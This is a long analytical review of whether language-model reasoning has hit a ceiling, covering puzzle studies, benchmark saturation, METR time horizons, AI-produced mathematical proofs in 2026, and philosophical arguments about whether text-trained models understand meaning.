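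The models' results varied by puzzle in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to the sixth level on logic formulas but failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Only DeepSeek solved the sixth level of Rubik's Cube. Almost every model failed Sudoku from the start. Neither a single general limit on reasoning nor a single general ability would produce this pattern.

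Utsho and colleagues' test can't support their conclusion that models rely on brittle shortcuts. They argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, whereas the models' reasoning got worse abruptly. But their own formula for the chance of success is the per-step reliability raised to the number of steps, which drops sharply even for a model that reasons genuinely but makes occasional mistakes. They also define the point of collapse as the place where accuracy falls fastest, and even a smooth decline has such a point. The study appears to be the newest run of Apple's puzzles, but its strongest models date from 2025, so it can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

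### From one generation's failure to a ceiling

Controlled puzzles are good at showing how a particular model fails. Together, these experiments suggest that the models of 2025 had at least two weaknesses. They made occasional slips in long routines, and they searched badly when few routes led to the goal. They needed better bookkeeping or checking to reduce the slips, and better planning to improve the search. More training might reduce both weaknesses, and neither is evidence that language models can't reason.

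Steady progress would look like a plateau on the Tower of Hanoi because each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Halving a model's error rate lets it complete about twice as many moves, which is enough for about one more disc. Cutting errors to a tenth would add little more than three. A model that has to write out every move also eventually reaches the limit on its output length. At ten tokens per move, a million tokens would be enough for 16 discs. This is a limit on writing rather than reasoning, and a person would also need 12 days to solve 20 discs at one move per second.

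On other puzzles, a seemingly basic failure can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small visual games whose rules the player has to work out. In April 2026, *The illusion of thinking* (Banks, 2026) contrasted people's score of 100 percent with 0.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then gave a plausible diagnosis of the next models' failures: Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of the game and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but failed to turn it into a plan. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent.

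Something similar happened with Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the introductory level, and in May 2026 the best models could beat the first stage of eight levels. Two months later, Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that two newer models had solved the game.

Seven months after the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were below 1 percent, three companies had models at or close to the maximum. A ceiling on the method would have stopped every model built with it, including these. Still, we can't tell from a high score how a model achieved it. Developers may have trained on similar games, and a model that masters ARC-AGI-3 might still do badly on another kind of puzzle. The whole field also did not improve together, since Inkling 2 Small, which came out in November 2026, scored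 2.55 percent.

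## What benchmark trends and work on unsolved problems show

Several models now score at or near 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can no longer show whether a newer model is better. A chart of the best scores will stay flat from now on, whatever happens to the models. Scores start to understate progress well before that point. Test designers often describe the chance of a correct answer with the logistic formula

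p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test and b is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Each further unit of ability raises it, to 73, 88, 95 and then 98 percent. The first unit adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3, although each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.7.

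| Ability | Score on easy questions (b = 0) | Score on hard questions (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

If a developer's models gained exactly one unit a year, their progress would seem to stall on easy questions and accelerate on hard ones.

### How fast reasoning benchmarks fill up

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. By about the end of August 2025, at least one of the three companies had reached 80 percent on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024, so the benchmarks with low scores were mostly new. The remaining two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, test video understanding. Among the benchmarks released before 2025, 10 were still below 80 percent and at most 27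 had reached it, a share of 73 percent or less. This contradicts the paper's claim that models had passed nearly all of those older benchmarks.

A score of 80 percent also leaves a lot of room for improvement. On the logistic scale, going from 80 to 95 percent takes a slightly larger gain in ability than going from 50 to 80. But the companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it, so the public record often ends while there is still progress to measure. After 2023 they began reporting many new tests in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none in reading comprehension or common sense.

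Deveci and Ataman suspect that high scores reflect a test's design and earlier exposure to its questions more than robust reasoning. Their evidence is that scores usually drop when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, but a harder test would be expected to lower scores anyway. To separate exposure from difficulty, researchers need new questions that are as hard as the old ones. The comparison between the 2024 and 2025 AIME was roughly such a test, and it hinted at some leakage.

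### Scales with more room

One remedy is to pool questions from many tests, so that some are always neither too easy nor too hard for current models. Epoch AI built a mathematics index this way. It adds to the formula above a number for how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, and estimates the models' abilities and the question values together. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of subjects on a similar scale.

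In April 2026, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: these two indices, METR's time horizons, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, repeating this as they added each data point. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted better than a single line. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did about as well as the pair, so the exact pace is uncertain.

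Six of the eight curves could not bend downwards, so this is a better test for acceleration than for a plateau. However, the winning pair of lines could have shown a slowdown, and its second line was steeper than its first.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight upward line fitting best, which means steady improvement. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not targeted with reinforcement learning. The data also covered only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change of pace.

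The pace seems to have picked up again since. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate comes from METR's study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

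In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such comparisons of speed. Saying that AI is "hitting the wall" or improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI ability. The logistic formula does not supply one, because it assumes that its units are equal. If Lewis is right, "twice as fast" may be partly a product of the scale, and so may any gradual slowdown. A complete stop would show on every scale because new models would no longer beat old ones, but on these measures they still do.

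### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon has units that are easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that a model's success falls with the logarithm of the human time. The chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is then

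p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where H is the 50 percent horizon and β says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to one hour.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March METR had put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, which led Cotra to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that in November recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had horizons of about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

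The measurements have become less precise as the horizons have grown. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved so many of METR's tasks that few were left to establish its limit. The longest tasks are also the least well measured. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming harder. They added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

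METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the slope and remains untested.

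Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the earlier part of the trend, when models were moving through the easier range, somewhat less impressive. It can't explain the gains of 2026, which started from five hours.

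Exponential growth in task length is also less remarkable than it looks. As the puzzle experiments illustrated, halving the error rate at each step of a long routine roughly doubles the length that a model can finish, so a doubling every few months could come largely from models becoming more reliable. Such a gain would still count as progress in reasoning.

### Mathematics that nobody had solved

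Unlike benchmarks, unsolved problems have no answers to leak, and mathematicians won't run out of hard ones. As recently as the summer of 2025, the models' best result in mathematics was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, won by models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result cost, on average, about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated this very roughly at $100 to $1,000. They counted 372 results, of which 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Of all the results, 42 percent came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer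 can check every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Unusually, the release states how many problems the model tried, about 4,000. The model got results on 9 percent of them and fully solved about 6 percent. Without the total, readers would have seen hundreds of successes and none of the roughly 3,600 failures. Still, mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, and the model spent hours rather than years on each.

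Later in October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can focus very sharply only for brief moments. Three mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and relies on a new auxiliary equation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. It also settles two other central conjectures that follow from local smoothing, including the Kakeya conjecture, which people first proved in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day.

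At the same time, OpenAI announced that its system had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, again with a proof checked in Lean. The hypothesis sets a minimum rate at which the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow with their size. Hundreds of papers had relied on it as an assumption. A model that mainly repeated the consensus in its training text would have been unlikely to refute it.

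The Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote on his website, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several different checking programs had accepted every step.

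Alpöge did part of the reasoning. By his own account, described in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore evidence of what an expert can do with a model and a proof checker, and it doesn't measure what the model could have done alone. The proof is also not yet readable. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a version in ordinary language passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

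Famous cases are a poor guide to a trend, because everyone hears about them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides a systematic count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the average was below one a year and the record was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which can be a matter of patient search, made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Two days after the count appeared, OpenAI resolved another famous problem by disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean has checked one counterexample.

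Opinions differ on how original the reasoning is. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in the solutions to two of the October problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" because the two problems were so far apart. He also notes the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. By that account, if the solutions cleverly reuse a human idea, they do what mathematicians often do.

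In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the results and doesn't expect anyone to deploy the new Fourier transform algorithm soon, since it is only a minuscule improvement on the old one. But the practical value of the results has no bearing on how much reasoning they took.

Language models are still improving at mathematical reasoning. The October release alone would be hard to reconcile with a plateau, and the count shows a change in pace too large for selection to explain. Any ceiling in this field is above the level of many problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

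### Science questions and research judgement

The contrary evidence comes mostly from outside mathematics. For *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025), experts in four sciences broke real research projects into typical steps, such as planning how to make a molecule or working out its structure from a spectrum. Models did worse on the resulting 1,125 questions than on ordinary science tests. GPT-5 scored 86 percent on the difficult version of GPQA, while the best model in each science scored between 60 and 75 percent on the new questions.

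Song and colleagues also found that gains had flattened. Making GPT-5 think harder brought little:

| Field | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70% | 69% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 60% |
| Materials science | 74% | 75% |
| Physics | 58% | 60% |

GPT-5 was only marginally better than o3 overall and clearly worse on eight kinds of question. The version of GPT-5 that answers without a chain of thought was only negligibly better than GPT-4o. Scores were low enough to leave room for improvement, so saturation of the test can't explain these small gains.

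One possible explanation is that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5, judging by its loss figures, so a comparison that leaves out reasoning would be expected to show little progress. When Song and colleagues compared two DeepSeek models that share a base, reasoning did help, raising accuracy from 65 to 100 percent on whether a molecule meets a standard rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth. They say explicitly that progress has not stalled, and they think discovery calls on other skills, such as framing a problem and interpreting imperfect evidence. The study predates the base models of 2026, whose much lower loss would make them a good test of whether the flat stretch was a limit or a pause.

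Some of the low scores probably have other causes. GPT-5 scored 85 percent on planning the synthesis of a molecule but 23 percent on deducing structures from spectra, and the benchmark includes tasks that even experts can't do without software. The leading models also tended to give the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which Song and colleagues attribute to similar training data. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, although an expert panel reviewed every question.

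METR's November update tested judgement more directly. Models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, connects these results to the difficulty of applying reinforcement learning where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

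### Work inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that METR's chart badly misleads people about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI with time horizons that Naam extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, all at 80 percent success. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that, at that success rate, the models handled internal tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam uses the index scores of the same models the companies had measured, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

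The mismatch is too large to dismiss, but it has several possible sources. One side of the comparison comes from Naam's conversion between scales, not from METR's measurements. The 80 percent standard also magnifies any unreliability unrelated to task length. In METR's formula, the 50 percent horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80 percent horizon, which is 4 times if β is 1 but about 100 times if β is 0.3, as it might be on messy work where short tasks often fail too. Two sets of tasks with the same 50 percent horizon could then have 80 percent horizons that differ by a factor of about 25. And if more than a fifth of requests can't be completed at all, perhaps because they lack vital information, no task is short enough to reach 80 percent. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

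As models improve, people may also give them harder work, which would hold down an internal success rate. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks are fixed, but they favour tasks that are well-defined enough to score. Naam points out this bias and credits METR with trying to fix it.

Naam wrote in September that he expected "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology" (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He disputes forecasts that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, but he does not claim a plateau. If he is right, the benchmark trends are real but overstate how much of a working day a model can take over.

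Models lag on some tasks where a program can't check the answer, including the philosophical arguments and the evaluations that nobody wanted. But progress also failed to speed up on WeirdML V2, which a program can score, and gains flattened on the science questions, which have definite answers, so the lack of an automatic check doesn't explain every lag. In WeirdML V2 a model gets only five tries, while in mathematics it can try thousands of arguments and have a computer check each one for almost nothing. The tasks that lag seem to include work without a reliable check, work with little feedback along the way, and work that depends on interpreting imperfect evidence. METR's tests of judgement are new, and Song and colleagues' results stop in 2025, so neither can show whether progress has plateaued or is only starting late.

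## Whether better reasoning scores amount to understanding language

A reasoning score counts right answers to questions that are usually worded to leave no doubt about what is being asked. Understanding language also means working out what someone meant by an ambiguous or incomplete sentence, and what follows from it. Formal proof checking has a similar gap. Lean can check every step of a proof, but a person has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture to see whether it means what mathematicians meant.

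A model can also get the right answer without using the meaning of the question. Bender and Koller (2020) recount in *Climbing towards NLU* that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments by relying on telltale words. Its performance fell to chance when researchers added versions of the questions with one part negated. Lenci points out in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* that translation programs reached professional quality without anyone seriously thinking they understood the texts.

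Still, reasoning and understanding are connected. In *Limits for Learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) hold that people who can't draw the right conclusions from a word don't really know what it means. On that view, good reasoning is necessary for understanding but may not be enough.

### The octopus argument

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the intent a speaker uses it to convey, and understanding as getting from e to i. Their first premise is that meaning links language to something outside it. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, the intent involves an actual window. Their second premise is that text prediction provides only the expressions, never the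 intents. The argument depends most on the third, that nobody could recover the intents from the expressions alone. If all three are right, more text won't help, because it only adds more expressions.

They support that last premise with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being caught, because B used to write such things. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

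The octopus has only overheard two people chatting, while a language model's training data includes survival guides and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner that finds general patterns doesn't have to memorise every reply.

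It is unclear what evidence would count against the argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. The paper predicts that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. But it also says that if translation programs trained on separate texts in two languages became accurate, this would show that translation does not require understanding. If every success is treated this way, no test result could refute the argument.

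### Meaning from other words, and from more than words

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the definition of meaning as reference and argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Knowing what "thief" means is largely a matter of knowing how it relates to stealing, property and guilt, and text contains a great deal of information about those relations. Many words, such as "unicorn", have a meaning even though they refer to nothing that exists.

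How much meaning a model can learn from text depends on the language. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines learning from assertions, passages that give indirect clues to meaning. It proves that assertions are enough if the language is strongly transparent, meaning roughly that an expression has the same value wherever it appears, but not in general. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) supports this with an experiment. It reports that models trained only on formulas from a transparent logical language learned to evaluate them consistently, but did much worse when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

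English is not transparent, but its text still carries some information about meaning. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used models' next-word probabilities to predict whether one sentence entailed another, with accuracy well above chance on many datasets. The test worked in the opposite direction from what their theory predicted, so they had to revise the theory. The result still counts against the claim that form contains no usable information about meaning.

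Another dispute is over whether models mean anything by their words. If Sita says a bat is stuck in the window, whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment seems to depend on what she intends. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues from such cases that a system without intentions can't mean anything by its words. A common reply is that models can refer to bats by deferring to the people who use the word, as most of us do with "quark". But even if a model means nothing by its words, it may still work out which kind of bat Sita meant, and that is the ability NLU researchers mostly want.

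The more practical reply is that current models learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, from interaction, or from training data that labels relations between sentences. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program. They say it would fail because it had never seen what programs do, though they concede that tests included with the code would provide some of this information. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers provides far more, because it involves running the programs the model writes.

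The octopus argument therefore applies to base models trained on text alone, and much less clearly to the products people use. But the extra information used to train those products covers some uses of language better than others, because much of language can't be checked automatically.

### Whether a model can learn "every"

Asher and colleagues offer a proof instead of a thought experiment. A model reads a list of statements such as "object 1 is blue" and "object 2 is not blue", and must judge whether "Every object is blue" is true. Knowing the meaning of "every" requires judging correctly for lists of any length, including infinite ones. This matters because entailment depends on the same concept. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Words such as "always", "never", "if" and "necessarily" also depend on it.

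The proof needs either of two assumptions. The first is that the probability a model gives to a list falls towards zero as the list grows. If each statement gets a probability of 0.99, a list of 1,000 gets only 0.004 percent. Asher and colleagues count "every" as learned only if the probability of every list that fits it stays above a fixed threshold, so the model must fail at some length. The second is that, before training, the model assigns equal probability to all rules for longer lists. Training on short lists then cannot favour "all objects are blue" over "the first 50 are blue and the rest vary". Asher and colleagues extend the result to all concepts above the lowest level of the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings by how complicated their definitions are.

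Neither assumption describes the task well. To answer whether everything on a list is blue, a model needs the probability of the answer given the list, not the probability of the list itself. It can assign an extremely low probability to a particular list of 1,000 objects and still assign a 99 percent probability to the answer being yes. A learner that treated all continuations as equally likely could not generalise about anything, whereas real networks favour some patterns over others from the start. Asher and colleagues say they don't know whether their claims hold under different assumptions about learning.

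People don't learn what "every" means by inspecting infinite lists. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that whenever a sentence of first-order logic follows from others, a finite proof of it exists. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture covers every dimension without treating them one at a time.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply to language models a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised about people. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past sums fit addition, but they also fit "quus", which equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in those sums shows that 68 plus 57 should be 125 rather than 5. Because the puzzle applies to people too, it can't by itself show that models understand less than people do. Barman and colleagues reply that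 a community keeps correcting a human speaker, while a model taking a benchmark is scored against a fixed list of answers. That is true during the test, but reinforcement learning also corrects a model repeatedly during training.

The proof is about learning, not memory, so it still holds when a model writes out its reasoning. But writing out the steps makes the task easier, since the model can go through the list and note after each object whether all have been blue so far. In principle, these steps add a lot of power. If their number grows polynomially with the input length, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). With unlimited steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of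 a computer, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains.

Those results show that suitable network settings exist, not that training will find them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines which problems a model can learn on short inputs and reliably extend to longer ones. Under an idealised account of learning, with a fixed vocabulary, these problems all fall in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that many simple processors could solve together in a fixed number of rounds. Writing out its reasoning doesn't take the model beyond this class unless it also gets a growing supply of unique labels for marking its place. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) concludes that computing a sentence's meaning from its parts lies outside TC⁰ if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true.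 But interpreting "every" seems to fall within the class, since the model only has to count the exceptions and see whether there are any.

Tools get around the difficulty because a model that can run code only needs to turn "Is everything blue?" into a short loop, which works on a list of any length. Asher and colleagues doubted that external tools would fix language understanding, because a model must still grasp the words that connect sentences. Their worry is fair for conversation, where nobody supplies a tidy list. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may extend what models can do, and say this fits their argument because tools add something that past use doesn't provide.

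### Belief, time and possibility

Walid Saba, who did this work at Northeastern University, objects more specifically that neural networks are "purely extensional" because they compute only with numbers. In logic, the extension of a phrase is the thing it picks out, and its intension is, roughly, the way it describes that thing. "3 + 2" and "the number of UN countries with a veto" both pick out 5, but Saba explains in *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) that only the first is sure to make "It will always be the case that ... is 5" true. He therefore expects neural networks to fail whenever a sentence is about belief, time or possibility, and he argues in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) that this will be so at any scale.

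The same difficulty arises in a puzzle. Ruth believes the mayor is honest, and the mayor is the thief. Does Ruth believe the thief is honest? Suppose the mayor is Ann, and Ruth, who knows Ann, thinks the thief is either Bob or Carl.

| Situation | Mayor | Thief | Is Ann honest? | Is the thief honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is actually the case | Ann | Ann | No | No |
| What Ruth thinks possible | Ann | Bob | Yes | No |
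| What Ruth also thinks possible | Ann | Carl | Yes | No |

On the reading philosophers call de dicto, the question is whether Ruth would accept the sentence "The thief is honest". The thief is dishonest in both situations she thinks possible, so the answer is no. On the de re reading, the question is about the person who is actually the thief, however Ruth would describe her. That person is Ann, and Ruth believes Ann is honest, so the answer is yes. If B means "Ruth believes that", the de dicto reading is B(honest(the thief)) and the de re reading is B(honest(x)), where x is whoever actually is the thief. If Ruth had never heard of Ann and only assumed that any mayor must be honest, even the de re answer would be doubtful. A good reply to the puzzle gives both readings or asks which one is meant.

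Expressions of time and possibility create the same ambiguity, with other dates or possible events in place of Ruth's beliefs. "Thirty years ago the mayor was a child" can mean that Ann, the current mayor, was a child then, or that the town had a child as mayor.

*Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (Saba, 2024) reports reasoning mistakes by language models, of which GPT-4 and Llama 3 did best. In one test, Devon knows that all clients are students, and Olga is a client. The models concluded that Devon knows Olga is a student, although the test didn't state that Devon knows she is a client. They also accepted "Madrid" as a replacement for "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about Maria's beliefs, and so concluded that she thinks Madrid was not always Madrid.

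Some of Saba's marking is questionable, though. In one example, Mary tells her friends something about Madrid, and Saba denies that she told them anything about the capital of Spain. She did on the de re reading, where "the capital of Spain" simply refers to Madrid. He also faults a model for concluding that John knows a dancer because he knows Maria, who is a dancer. Most people would accept that conclusion even if John had no idea that Maria dances. Saba listed de re and de dicto readings among the tests he had yet to report.

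Saba's explanation is weaker than his examples. A computer running a logic program also handles only numbers, yet Saba thinks such programs can represent intension. Lenci notes that a modern network gives even the same word a different vector in each context. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" therefore start out with different representations, and the model has to learn when one can replace the other. That may be difficult, but the design doesn't prevent it. Saba's complaint about the "missing text phenomenon" (described in Lynch 2023, *EAI Researcher*) is more persuasive. People leave out whatever they expect listeners to fill in with common sense, as when a waiter says that the corner table wants another beer.

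### What the experiments have found

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 to test this kind of common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Changing one word reverses the answer, so grammar alone doesn't help. Guessing gets half the questions right. In a 2016 contest on similar pronoun questions, the best program scored 58 percent. By 2019, several language models fine-tuned on such sentences scored above 90 percent. The challenge's designers had expected that passing it would require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which Marcus co-wrote, accepts that models had beaten the test but not that they had acquired common sense.

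A different line of work asks whether models learn language in anything like the way people do. Noam Chomsky has argued that they tell us little about human language because they would learn impossible languages, with rules no human language uses, just as easily. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered an English collection of about 100 million words, for instance by shuffling or reversing the words or putting a verb's ending four words after the verb. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on each version. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most easily and had the most trouble with randomly shuffled text. But in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and colleagues extended the comparison to more languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real language and its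 impossible counterpart about equally well. The question is still open, but it concerns grammar more than meaning, so a model that learns differently from a child could still understand what it reads.

Barman and colleagues' tests from October 2026 are closer to semantic inference. They used ten small and mid-sized open models, with the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models turned off. In one experiment, a model turned a word problem into a formula and then applied its formula to a new story with the same structure. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6 and 90.2 percent when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 percent when they had to use their own formulas. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of this gap between the two models.

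When the new problems contained 13-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell to 43.5 percent. It scored only 45.3 percent with the same values but without the formula, so much of the difficulty was probably arithmetic.

The researchers also gave models a step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of five-digit sums right and 39 percent of 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct steps. In one case its steps led to 100,000, but it still gave the right answer, 96,460. It evidently had another way of adding, so a right answer was poor evidence that it had followed the rule. The same caution applies to explanations of what a text means.

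Language models still make mistakes with "every", but the failures have shifted to longer lists. In 2023 Asher and colleagues found that BERT wrongly said everything was blue in all five of their false examples, each with two objects. A similar model, RoBERTa, failed every false example with five or more objects. The 2026 study asked Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Telling it to scan for a counterexample helped on short and moderate lists, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

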